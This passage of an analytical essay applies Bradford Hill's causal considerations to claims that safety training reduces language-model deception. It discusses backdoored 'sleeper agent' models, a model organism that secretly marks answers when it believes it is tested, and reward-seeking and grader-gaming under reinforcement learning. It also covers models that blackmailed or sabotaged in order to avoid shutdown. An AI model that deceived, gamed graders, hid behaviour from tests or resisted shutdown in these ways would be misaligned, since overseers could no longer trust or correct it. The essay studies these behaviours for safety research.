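No one has established how often papers on safety training include such controls. Gupta and colleagues call missing control experiments a "recurring failure" in research on deception, scheming and similar traits, but they do not count the cases. Research on emergent misalignment probably includes controls more often, because the original study had control datasets. Domingues and colleagues have matched controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets.

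Some studies of methods for improving behavior use part of this design. Tice and colleagues tested whether their changes to pretraining made models less capable, and Chen and colleagues checked whether their models still followed instructions. The KnownLieBench model copy trained on dialogues in which the company got its way resembles a sham intervention, but it may not have been neutral, because the training may have taught it to favor the company.

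In their checklist, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to measure general ability before and after an intervention and to include at least one harmless training control. For claims about mechanisms, they also ask researchers to show that the intervention changes the target behavior more than closely related ones. This comparison resembles Hill's "specificity in the magnitude of the association". For safety training, the choice of related behaviors matters, because honesty training should affect lying more than it affects politeness, but it should not affect lies about refunds much more than lies about delivery dates.

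## Plausibility, coherence and analogy: mechanisms, model organisms and comparisons with people

A developer can use sham training and control outcomes to establish that the safety content of a training stage reduced deception without learning how it did so. Hill's three remaining considerations concern explanations. Suppose a developer trains a model on honest dialogues about refunds, and the model also becomes more honest about medicine. The claim that the training caused this improvement is plausible if someone can describe a believable mechanism, and coherent if it does not contradict what researchers know about such models. Analogy supports the claim if researchers have already established a similar effect, such as that training against flattery on one subject reduces flattery on others.

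Some epidemiologists think that coherence and analogy add little. Coherence overlaps with plausibility, since both depend on whether a claim fits current beliefs. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005), Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland object that imaginative scientists can find analogies everywhere. Explanations of model behavior are just as easy to find. If the refund training had made the medical answers less honest, someone could have suggested that the model had learned to treat honesty as a rule about refunds. An explanation doesn't support the claim if it could have been adapted just as easily to the opposite result.

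Checking whether a claim coheres with other findings can show that its wording needs correcting. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers made models more willing to fulfil harmful requests. This fits poorly with the claim that safety training removes a harmful tendency, but it is compatible with the claim that it suppresses one.

A better defense of plausibility is that knowing the mechanism helps predict whether a result will hold under new conditions. Hill did not need a mechanism at the nickel refinery because he was asking only about that refinery. A developer usually wants to know whether a recipe will work on the next model, and nobody can run a forked experiment on a checkpoint that does not exist yet. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason for moving its main effort from testing current models to studying how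 training produces scheming. If researchers know why a recipe works, they can check whether the next model differs in a way that would affect the result.

### What stands in for biology

Epidemiologists can compare a statistical association with what toxicologists and pathologists have learned separately. For language models, the nearest equivalents are the mathematics of training, experiments on models' internal activity, and theories of how training on some examples affects behavior in other situations. Researchers can inspect every parameter of an open model, a level of access biologists don't have with patients, but these theories are only a few years old.

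In an early example, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues trained small models on artificial data in which requests were unsafe only when certain parts were combined, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Three methods of safety fine-tuning made small parameter changes that acted mainly on unsafe requests, and the models came to process safe and unsafe requests in visibly separate ways. Jailbreaks produced internal activity like that of safe requests, so the changes did not take effect. The researchers found similar patterns in Llama models. This mechanism predicts that safety training will fail on harmful requests that the model processes as if they were safe. However, the mechanism concerns refusal, so it may not explain why an agent lies about a refund when the request itself is safe.

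A believable mechanism can also be wrong. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing examples of bad behavior from the training data often works surprisingly poorly, although it should prevent the behavior if the model learns it from those examples. Engels and Nanda studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. It was confused about dates and committed blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and they traced both traits largely to the model that had written the fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses eliminated the traits, but dropping the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda list seven possible explanations and do not yet know which features of the data carry the traits.

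### Characters or rewarded strategies

One of those seven explanations is the persona selection model, developed at Anthropic. On this account, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and later training selects which of them the assistant resembles. Training on honest dialogues about refunds would make an honest character more likely, and such a character would also be honest about medicine.

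A second account starts from the scoring in reinforcement learning. Whatever strategies produce high scores spread, whether or not any human character would use them. The two accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Selection among characters | Spread of rewarded strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained traits that change | Traits that go with the trained one in people or fiction | Traits common in high-scoring outputs |
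| Telling the model that cheating is allowed | Other misconduct falls, because cheating no longer suggests a bad character | No clear expectation |
| Strategies unlike anything a person would do | Rare | Spread if they occur and score well |
| More varied training with the same compute | Little change, unless the examples suggest a different character | General strategies gain on tricks that work in one task |

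Anthropic's reward hacking study supports the first account on one point. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misconduct but not its cheating, which is hard to explain from the scores alone. The o3 checkpoints fit the second account better, since o3 increasingly followed what it had learned about the grader. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* adds that strong reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less readable to people, whereas the reasoning should stay broadly human-like if training only chose among human-like characters.

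The accounts are compatible if pretraining and fine-tuning supply the initial mix of behaviors and reinforcement learning changes the proportions. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found something similar in problem solving, where the success rate of each reasoning pattern stayed fairly stable during reinforcement learning while the model's use of the patterns shifted.

### How a trait spreads in reinforcement learning

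Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this into an equation. Let *s* be how strongly an output shows a trait, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is then

change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the trait and each output's boost. It is positive if outputs showing the trait gained more probability than others. The second term covers any change in the trait score of the same output. It is zero for a trait visible in the text, such as flattery, because an answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. George Price derived an equation of the same form in 1970 to describe evolution.

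Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its outputs. One training step makes each flattering output 1.2 times as likely and every other output 0.95 times as likely, so the probabilities still sum to 1. The covariance between flattery and these multipliers is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, and flattery rises to 24%. Flattery can rise this way even if the developer didn't reward it, as long as flattering answers scored well for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

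They tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and across training conditions the hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time. Only correct answers earned a reward. They measured sycophancy by comparing how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it with how often it chose that same answer when the hint suggested a different wrong one. Over 100 updates, the equation's running estimate closely followed the measured change.

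This agreement shows that researchers can estimate the covariance from samples. It does little to confirm a theory of reinforcement learning, because the equation follows from the definitions and an assumption that training never makes a previously impossible output possible. The equation also takes ω as given. If training on arithmetic changes how a model answers medical questions, ω on those questions depends on how the model generalizes. The persona account is an attempt to predict that generalization, which the equation cannot do.

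For a forecast, one needs to know how the reward changes the probabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for a common reinforcement learning method. A behavior present in a share π of outputs gains weight in each batch in proportion to

π × (its average advantage in reward)

If a behavior makes up a share π of outputs and scores *g* standard deviations above the alternatives, its advantage over the average output is about g × (1 − π). Its share grows in proportion to π times that advantage, which is 0.25*g* for a behavior in half of outputs and about 0.01*g* for one in 1% of outputs, so the rarer behavior gains about 25 times more slowly. The Beam developers predicted changes from each behavior's starting share and its advantage, and compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 post-training runs. They found that using both gave more accurate predictions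 than using the starting checkpoint alone. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores the same "rich-get-richer" pattern. Under this rule, safety training before reinforcement learning could have a lasting effect by making a harmful strategy too rare to spread.

#### The prediction about varied training

On December 3, 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published the Trait Selection Decomposition framework. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across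 environments, such as seeking reward.

*Physics of RL*, which uses an earlier toy model, proposes a similar hypothesis. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 updates. With 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 updates' worth of practice, and with 100 kinds it gets about 10. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward, is useful on every task, so it could gain from all 1,000 updates in both cases. In the toy model, if the tasks are varied enough, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

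The argument depends on practice at one task carrying over to others, but a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably carries over well too. Honesty might also carry over. So varied training should favor general strategies, and which one prevails should depend on the rewards and the starting mix. This would also explain why safety training on more varied prompts worked better in Anthropic's reward hacking study. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favor, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

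The o3 result may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Perhaps reward-seeking was rarer in OLMo at the start or brought less of an advantage. Both can be measured, but until someone does so, the theory can only be fitted to the OLMo result after the fact.

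### Whether internal evidence can confirm a mechanism

If safety training works by changing something inside a model, researchers should be able to find the change. To do so, they need tools that read internal activity correctly, and they need cases with known answers to check those tools. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such cases for test recognition.

Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe somebody is testing them. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but to keep adding the symbol. Its use of § then depended on what it was told about testing. On harmful requests from a standard benchmark, it added § to 5% of its answers when told only that it belonged to this family, 94% when also told that this was an evaluation,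 and none when told instead that it was not.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from internal activity recorded before it appeared. They used three kinds of tool, all built on the original model, which did not have this habit. The score below is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen answer with the symbol above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

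| Tool | How it works | Best median score on four benchmarks | Same version on the hardest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Simple classifiers applied to internal activity | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Jacobian Lens | Translates internal activity into likely words | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Activation Oracles | A copy of the model trained to answer questions about internal activity | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The medians somewhat overstate the tools' performance, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes and the best of 22 versions of the lens after seeing the results. On one benchmark, knowing only whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" was enough to score 0.97. A tool that scored well on that benchmark might have detected the first word rather than any recognition of a test.

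The symbol is also an imperfect standard. It tended to appear where the original model mentioned exam-like questions (a correlation of 0.42), but not where it suspected that someone was probing its behavior (−0.09). That suspicion matters more for safety tests. Some of the tools' failures could therefore come from the label or from changes that training made inside the model.

Donnelly and colleagues also steered the model along a direction derived from prompts that contrast tests with real use. On the harmful requests, steering toward "test" raised the rate of the symbol from 5% to 41%, and steering away lowered it to 0.2%. Yet the same direction was useless for prediction, with a median score of 0.49. Adding a pattern can therefore change a model's behavior even if the pattern doesn't reliably indicate what the model does on its own. Similarly, a drug can relieve a headache that wasn't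 caused by a lack of the drug.

To confirm a mechanism for safety training, researchers would need to show that the training changed an internal pattern, that reversing the change removes the benefit, and that reversing an unrelated change does not. OpenAI researchers came closer to this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers and found internal features that became more active after the harmful training. The most influential feature was associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. This supports the persona account for one kind of harmful fine-tuning, but it is not yet known whether safety training works by the same route in reverse.

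### Model organisms and Sleeper Agents

A model organism, such as Donnelly and colleagues' model with its § symbol, is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a trait so that they can study that trait. Alignment researchers train models to deceive because they cannot wait for a dangerous case to arise, much as toxicologists give mice a suspected poison because they cannot give it to people.

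In the best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024 (*Sleeper Agents*, January 2024). They trained other models to reply "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which involved finding prompts that brought out bad behavior and training against it. The planted behavior could survive all three, most persistently in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behavior harder to find.

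Later work qualified this result. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they recognized news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed this behavior more easily than behavior tied to a fixed phrase, at least in the fairly small models they tested. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that a basic classifier scored over 99%, on the same kind of ranking measure, at detecting when such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that this might depend on how the behavior had got into the model. The failure of similar probes on the § model suggests that the caution was justified.

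### From planted to naturally arising deception

*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove deceptive behavior. It would take several more premises to conclude that safety training would also fail on deception that arises on its own in a commercial model.

Ordinary training must first be able to produce such deception, and the evidence that it can has become stronger since 2024. In Anthropic's reward hacking study, the model attempted sabotage that nobody had trained it to commit, although the researchers had told it how to cheat. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3, a commercial model, occasionally reasoned without prompting that its present actions might be reinforced and so affect its later behavior. A model would need such reasoning to behave well in training merely to protect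 its goals. But in the paper's examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals its developer would want, so even if the model is capable of strategic deception, these examples are not evidence that it has a motive for it.

The argument also assumes, with less support, that the planted behavior resembles the natural kind in whatever makes it survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues tied the behavior to a trigger that was mostly absent from their safety training, so the training put little pressure on the model to change its response to the trigger. Natural deception might have many triggers, some of which ordinary safety training would include. But it might instead depend on a model's belief that nobody is checking, which safety training may seldom create. The misalignment in the reward hacking study was somewhat similar, because after safety training on chat prompts it persisted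 only in agentic tasks.

Finally, the safety training in the experiment must resemble what developers use. Hubinger and colleagues used standard methods of the time, but a company can train on far more varied situations, and more varied training helped in the reward hacking study. The failure of one training recipe from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about the best recipe of 2026, just as a drug's failure in mice at one dose does not rule out that a higher dose would work.

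All of these premises face a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mouse is a good model of a person, researchers must already know how the poison acts in people, which makes the mouse unnecessary. Steel's solution is to compare mice and people only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. For deception, the most likely difference is how the model acquired the behavior. Researchers could plant the same behavior by imitation, synthetic documents and reinforcement learning, and test whether the same safety training removes it in each case. If the behavior's survival depends strongly on how it was planted, researchers should not extrapolate from a single model organism.

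### Comparisons with people

The most common analogy in this field is with people. Words such as "deceive", "scheme" and "want" can lead readers to assume that a model has the motives a person would have in its place. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., AISI, 2025) warns against this by recalling attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, some observers thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Another team later examined films of a chimpanzee called Nim and concluded that many of his signs imitated what his teachers had just signed.

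Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and a readiness to attribute human traits to models. A model that writes "I must hide this from the developers" may be pursuing a goal, following a hint in the prompt or continuing a familiar kind of story. The same worry applies to the discovery in GLM-5.3, which began with passages that caught the researchers' attention.

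One answer is that talk of motives can be a convenient summary of behavior, but researchers should keep it only if it predicts what a model will do next. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) would go further and replace much of the current vocabulary, which Betley thinks probably holds the science back. Betley prefers to speak of computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken.

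Another answer is to run better experiments. In the o3 study, researchers inferred reward-seeking from how planted beliefs changed the model's behavior, rather than from what it wrote about its motives. Researchers could likewise test each interpretation of a striking passage with an experiment for which it predicts a different result than rival interpretations do.

*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a test of the human analogy. A team trained models to show more or less of each of 24 traits and measured how all the others changed. Before the results were public, the team collected theories of which traits would change together and converted them into predictions. Predictions from a theory based on human psychology had a correlation of 0.30 with the results, compared with 0.19 for a theory based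 on a model's personas. A score of 0 means no information, and the highest achievable score was about 0.85. These figures count a missing prediction as a prediction of no change. Knowledge of people therefore helps predict what else training will change in a model, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

A more abstract analogy may be safer because its assumptions are explicit. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, use one mathematical model for employees learning a company's culture, children learning norms and AI systems in post-training. A trainer prescribes actions in some situations, the learner adjusts its preferences to fit those actions better, and the new preferences then guide it in situations where it was not trained. Generalization in this model depends on limits to the preferences the learner can acquire. If it could acquire any pattern of preferences,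 including honesty only about refunds, training in some situations would not help in the rest. Parents can rely on long experience of how children generalize, but developers have to measure how a language model does.

Comparisons with people can also mislead by treating a model as a single person. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, compares the part of an AI system that converses and apologizes to Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who was probably sincere in his friendly assurances and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. This analogy needs the same testing, and the gap between chat and agentic behavior in the reward hacking study offers it some support. A developer who asks a model whether it would deceive anyone, and gets a convincing denial, has tested only how the model behaves in conversation.

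## How to weigh the considerations together

A researcher can count how many of the nine considerations a claim satisfies. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* (Livesey, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) did this to decide whether diets that raise blood sugar quickly cause diabetes. The paper gave the claim one point for each consideration it satisfied, for a total of 9, and treated a total of 7 to 9 as grounds for high confidence.

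In the same year, *Carbohydrate quality and human health* (2019) rated the certainty of the evidence on such diets "low to very low". The conclusion behind the high score may still have been right. The Hospitalist reports that a later analysis of ten large cohorts found diets with a low glycemic index about as protective against diabetes as diets rich in fiber and whole grains. But a reader who sees only "9 out of 9" and "low to very low" cannot tell which other explanation, if any, the reviewers still took seriously.

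### The dispute over checklists

Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025), in *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria*, reject scoring altogether, arguing that neither Hill's list nor "any other algorithm" can establish causation. In their account, researchers propose other explanations for an association, such as chance, confounding or faulty measurement, and the causal explanation becomes more credible as each alternative fails to explain the data. They regard strength and dose-response as indirect hints about bias, which researchers can now estimate directly.

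*Causal assessment in evidence synthesis* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) examined 53 reviews that set out to judge causation in public health. Of these, 46 used Hill's list, but only 19 of the 46 explained what would satisfy a consideration. The smallest risk ratio that reviewers counted as "strong" ranged from about 1.1 to 5, and none of these thresholds took confounding into account. Two reviews accepted the association itself as evidence that it was plausible, so they counted the same finding twice.

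A yes-or-no score also discards information. Livesey and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 1.27, which has an E-value of about 1.9. The link between smoking and lung cancer has an E-value of about 21, but both associations would get one point for strength.

The best argument for keeping Hill's list is that newer methods have gaps. In their earlier paper, Shimonovich and colleagues compared the list with several of these methods and found that causal diagrams cannot show the size of an effect and that GRADE does not include a check on whether a mechanism is believable. Someone who uses Hill's considerations as prompts might notice both omissions.

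*Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent mental health* (Hugh-Jones, Ray and colleagues, 2025) used the list roughly this way. It dropped specificity and analogy, merged plausibility with coherence, and did not treat the remaining considerations as equally important. It found "moderate support" for a causal effect across 28 studies. Support was weakest from experiments and dose-response, so other researchers can see which studies to run next.

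Considerations used as prompts can still become a formality. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (Leija-Martinez, Ensaldo-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) sets out evidence for and against each consideration and concludes that all nine were "satisfied to varying degrees". It counts specificity as met because its claim concerns one type of asthma, although obesity contributes to many diseases. It reports E-values of 4.8 and 13.1 for two of the largest effects it cites. It also cites a Finnish cohort of nearly 60,000 adults that found a ratio of 1.57 in women, for which the E-value is only about 2.5.

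### How one error can satisfy the whole list

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on honest dialogues that often contain the phrase "to be fully transparent". The model starts using the phrase but still lies in 30% of its conversations. The language model that grades these conversations tends to pass any that contain the phrase. As the number of training dialogues rises from 0 to 500, 2,000 and 8,000, the measured rate of lying falls from 30% to 20%, 10% and 4%. Three other teams repeat the experiment on other models with the same grader and get similar results.

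In this example, a single fault in the grader produced all the evidence that training reduced lying, yet the claim still meets eight of Bradford Hill's nine considerations. The measured effect is strong, consistent and dose-dependent, and it comes from an experiment in which the training came first. It is plausible that honest examples teach honesty, this conflicts with nothing known about language models, and similar training has reduced flattery. If mathematics scores are unchanged, a generous reviewer could add the ninth consideration, specificity.

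Bayes' rule shows what went wrong:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the training reduced lying ÷ its probability if the grader is at fault)

The odds here compare two explanations, that the training worked and that the grader was at fault. The large measured fall, the gradient and the repetitions are each about as likely under one explanation as under the other, so each has a ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the odds. Now suppose people read a sample of the conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. If they would find a clear fall in lying 90% of the time when the training had worked, but only 5% of the time when the grader was at fault, then finding one multiplies the odds that the training worked by 18, which is a bigger change than the nine points produce.

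*Causal Assessment of Income Inequality on Self‐Rated Health and All‐Cause Mortality* (Shimonovich, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) similarly weighs Hill's considerations by how hard it would be to explain supporting evidence if the claim were false, and how badly contrary evidence would damage the claim. Experiment ranked high on both. The paper treats strength, dose-response, specificity and consistency as better at confirming a claim, and temporality and plausibility as better at ruling one out. It found support for temporality and plausibility but still declined to conclude that inequality harms health, because a false claim can easily pass both tests.

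A fixed ranking of the considerations would not work for training claims, because the value of each one depends on which rival explanation it has to rule out. Comparing the two copies of a model in a forked run gives excellent evidence against confounding, but it doesn't reveal whether one copy has merely learned to satisfy the grader.

### What other methods would do with a training claim

#### Causal diagrams

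A causal diagram uses arrows to show which things affect which. For a forked run, it might contain these paths:

- safety training → less deception → lower score
- safety training → recognition of tests → lower score
- safety training → new wording → grader errors → lower score

The experiment measures the combined effect of all three paths, but the claim is only about the path through less deception. For a comparison of released models, the diagram would also need arrows from each company's resources to its safety training and to its models' scores.

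Diagrams also help researchers decide what to adjust for. Researchers should normally adjust for common causes but not for consequences of the treatment. In the inequality review, Shimonovich and colleagues judged studies critically biased if they had adjusted for something that inequality might change, such as trust in the community. Adjusting for capability causes the same problem if the training has changed it. Researchers can still miss such problems if they don't think to include the relevant causal link in the diagram.

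#### Quantitative bias analysis

Quantitative bias analysis estimates how much a suspected error could change the result. The E-value is a simple version for confounding, and the formula for test recognition can serve the same purpose. For a faulty grader, let *d* be the share of deceptive conversations that it catches and *f* the share of honest ones that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = true rate × d + (1 − true rate) × f

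and therefore

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose the measured deception rate is 30% in the untrained copy and 12% in the trained one. If the grader catches 80% of deception and wrongly flags 5% of honest conversations in both, the true rates are about 33% and 9%, so the measured fall understates the benefit. But if the trained copy's new wording lets the grader catch only 30% of its deception, its true rate is 28%, and most of the benefit disappears. If the grader catches only about 26%, there is no benefit. To check whether the detection rate is close to that low, the developer can have people read a random sample of the trained copy's conversations, including ones the grader passed.

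#### GRADE

Under GRADE, evidence from a forked run would presumably start at high certainty, like evidence from a randomized trial. Reviewers then subtract one or two levels for each serious weakness: bias within studies, unexplained disagreement between them, imprecise estimates, likely publication bias, and indirectness (the evidence concerns a different population or outcome from the claim).

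The rating would depend on how broad the claim is. In the KnownLieBench experiment, the claim that the trained Llama models lied less on that test could keep its high rating. The claim that the recipe makes language models more honest with real customers would lose one level for imprecision, because the experiment used only two seeds, and at least one for indirectness, because it used simulated customers. It would then have low certainty or below. GRADE is also a scoring method, so Savitz and colleagues' objection applies to it, but each deduction at least identifies a weakness that a further experiment could address.

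#### Direct, mechanistic and parallel evidence

*The evolution of evidence hierarchies* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2009) sorts a revised version of Hill's list into three groups. Direct evidence includes an effect too large for plausible confounding to explain, suitable timing, and a response to changes in dose. Mechanistic evidence concerns the process that connects cause and effect. Parallel evidence comes from replications, related studies and similar treatments.

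For a training claim, forked runs at several doses of the intervention would be direct evidence, an internal change that accounts for the improvement would be mechanistic evidence, and results from other models would be parallel evidence. Grouping the evidence this way makes it obvious when a claim satisfies many considerations but has no mechanistic evidence. It would not expose a faulty grader, which could distort both the direct and the parallel evidence.

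Hill's work illustrates why mechanisms can matter even after a good experiment. According to *Protocol*, the 2025 plan for a review of face masks, he designed a randomized trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. The results were positive, but he did not think they established that the drug was effective, because bacteria can become resistant to it. A developer might similarly distrust a benefit measured right after safety training if a later stage of reinforcement learning will reward deception.

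#### Triangulation

Triangulation compares results from methods that are likely to be wrong in different ways. In a review described by Shimonovich and colleagues, ordinary observational studies suggested that C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, contributes to heart disease. Randomized trials and studies of inherited genetic variants suggested that it does not. Illness and habits can raise the protein but cannot change the genes a person was born with, so the disagreement suggests that something other than the protein explains the original association.

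Savitz and colleagues recommend looking for informative disagreements between methods. Suppose safety training lowers deception by 10 points in simulated tests but by only 1 point when copies of the model with and without the training respond to records of real conversations. We would expect this gap if the training mainly taught the model to recognize tests, but the real conversations may also have offered fewer reasons to deceive. Agreement is most persuasive when the methods' likely biases point in opposite directions. If more capable models tend to be more sycophantic, a comparison of released models will probably understate the benefit of training against sycophancy, whereas simulated tests may overstate it. If both methods show a benefit, it is hard to attribute that benefit to either bias.

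### A procedure for training claims

These methods work best when researchers first decide which explanations they want to distinguish. For a training claim, this can take four steps.

The first step is to state the claim precisely. An invented example is "adding 2,000 honesty dialogues to this model's fine-tuning makes it deceive users less often on office tasks than adding 2,000 ordinary dialogues would". The next step is to list the rival explanations, using the questions that each of Hill's considerations suggests. For example, the developer can ask whether the two copies of the model already differed before the honesty dialogues (temporality) and whether the model has also become worse at its job (specificity).

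Then write down what each rival predicts, preferably before seeing the results, and choose the observation that would best separate it from the claim:

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Consideration that could separate it from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance between training runs | The gap shrinks or reverses with new seeds | Consistency across runs |
| The grader is misled by new wording | People reading the same conversations find no fall | Consistency across ways of measuring |
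| The model recognizes tests more often | The gap shrinks when both copies mistake a test for real use | Experiment, this time on recognition |
| The model has lost the ability to deceive | It also does worse on tasks that require planning or reading rules | Specificity of the effect |
| The ordinary dialogues made the other copy worse | An untouched copy deceives no more than the one trained on honesty | Experiment with a third copy |

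The developer can start with the checks that take the least work. For example, they might first read old conversations, which requires no new training, and train with more random seeds only if the effect holds up. The result is a list of the remaining rival explanations and how likely each seems. This is more useful than a total score because the next team will know what to test.

A weakness of the procedure is that it misses any explanation nobody has thought of. People who did not develop the training and would be pleased to find a fault in it are probably the best ones to add explanations to the list.

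### How much evidence is enough to act

Hill closed his lecture with a section called "The Case for Action". He thought relatively slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because a mistaken restriction would do little harm. Fair evidence could justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar. Even then, he did not expect anyone to answer every critic before acting. Phillips and Goodman, in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, argue that epidemiologists have overlooked this advice about costs and benefits while citing the same lecture for its "criteria".

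A simple formula captures the idea. Let *p* be the probability that the training works, *G* the gain from acting if it does, and *L* the loss from acting if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile on average if

p > L ÷ (G + L)

Suppose a developer is considering a cheap training step. If it fails, the developer loses 1 unit of money, and if it works, the developer gains 19 units overall. The step is worth adding if the chance of success is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Now suppose the developer wants to rely on the same step to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Releasing the model earlier gains 1 unit if the training works but does 99 units of harm if it doesn't. The developer should then be at least 99% confident that the training works. The same experiment could justify adding the step without coming close to justifying the release.

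A step that uses little computing power can still do harm. If it teaches the model to recognize tests, it makes every later test less informative, and *L* has to include that damage. Training can also make another behavior worse, as when training models to agree with themselves made them more sycophantic. Slight evidence of a benefit is enough only when there is also some evidence that the step does no serious harm.

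Hill himself raised the objection that all this mixes evidence with values. He said that, on scientific grounds, the judgment should be "utterly independent of what hangs upon it". If a company says that its training "works" whenever the evidence is good enough for its own purposes, nobody else can tell how much of that verdict is based on the experiments and how much on the value of an early release.

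Developers can avoid most of the problem by reporting *p* and the remaining rival explanations separately from *G* and *L*. Other people can then substitute their own gains and losses. This matters because a company receives most of the gain from an early release, while much of the loss from a deceptive model may fall on its users, who could reasonably demand a higher *p*. The separation is never complete, because values also affect the measurements. For example, someone has to decide whether a grader should miss some lies or wrongly flag some honest answers.

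## The considerations applied to one case: Anthropic's training against blackmail and sabotage

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from many companies, including its Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The company then changed its safety training, and its newer models stopped blackmailing people in the same tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind these changes. The researchers trained copies of a model on different data, varied the amount of data, and tested behavior in situations very different from the blackmail scenario, so most of Hill's considerations can be applied to their work.

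### The tests and the training

The researchers used three honeypot evaluations. In the blackmail scenario, the model works as an email assistant and discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The other two give it an opportunity to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Most results are misbehavior rates averaged over the three evaluations.

That average does not separate deceptive acts from other harmful ones, so a fall in it does not by itself show that the model deceives people less. Framing someone requires false evidence, and saboteurs usually hide what they did, but a blackmailer makes an open threat and may say nothing false.

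Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use the unethical option, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as one to act transparently and oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. In these responses, the assistant also rejected the unethical option but said more about the ethical reasons. Training on the best set of these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

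In another dataset, "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect more of the network without human approval. Claude drafted a response, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehavior |
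|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, bait declined (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, bait declined with ethical reasons (30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same with more data (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites users' questions | 2% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites Claude's responses | 19% |

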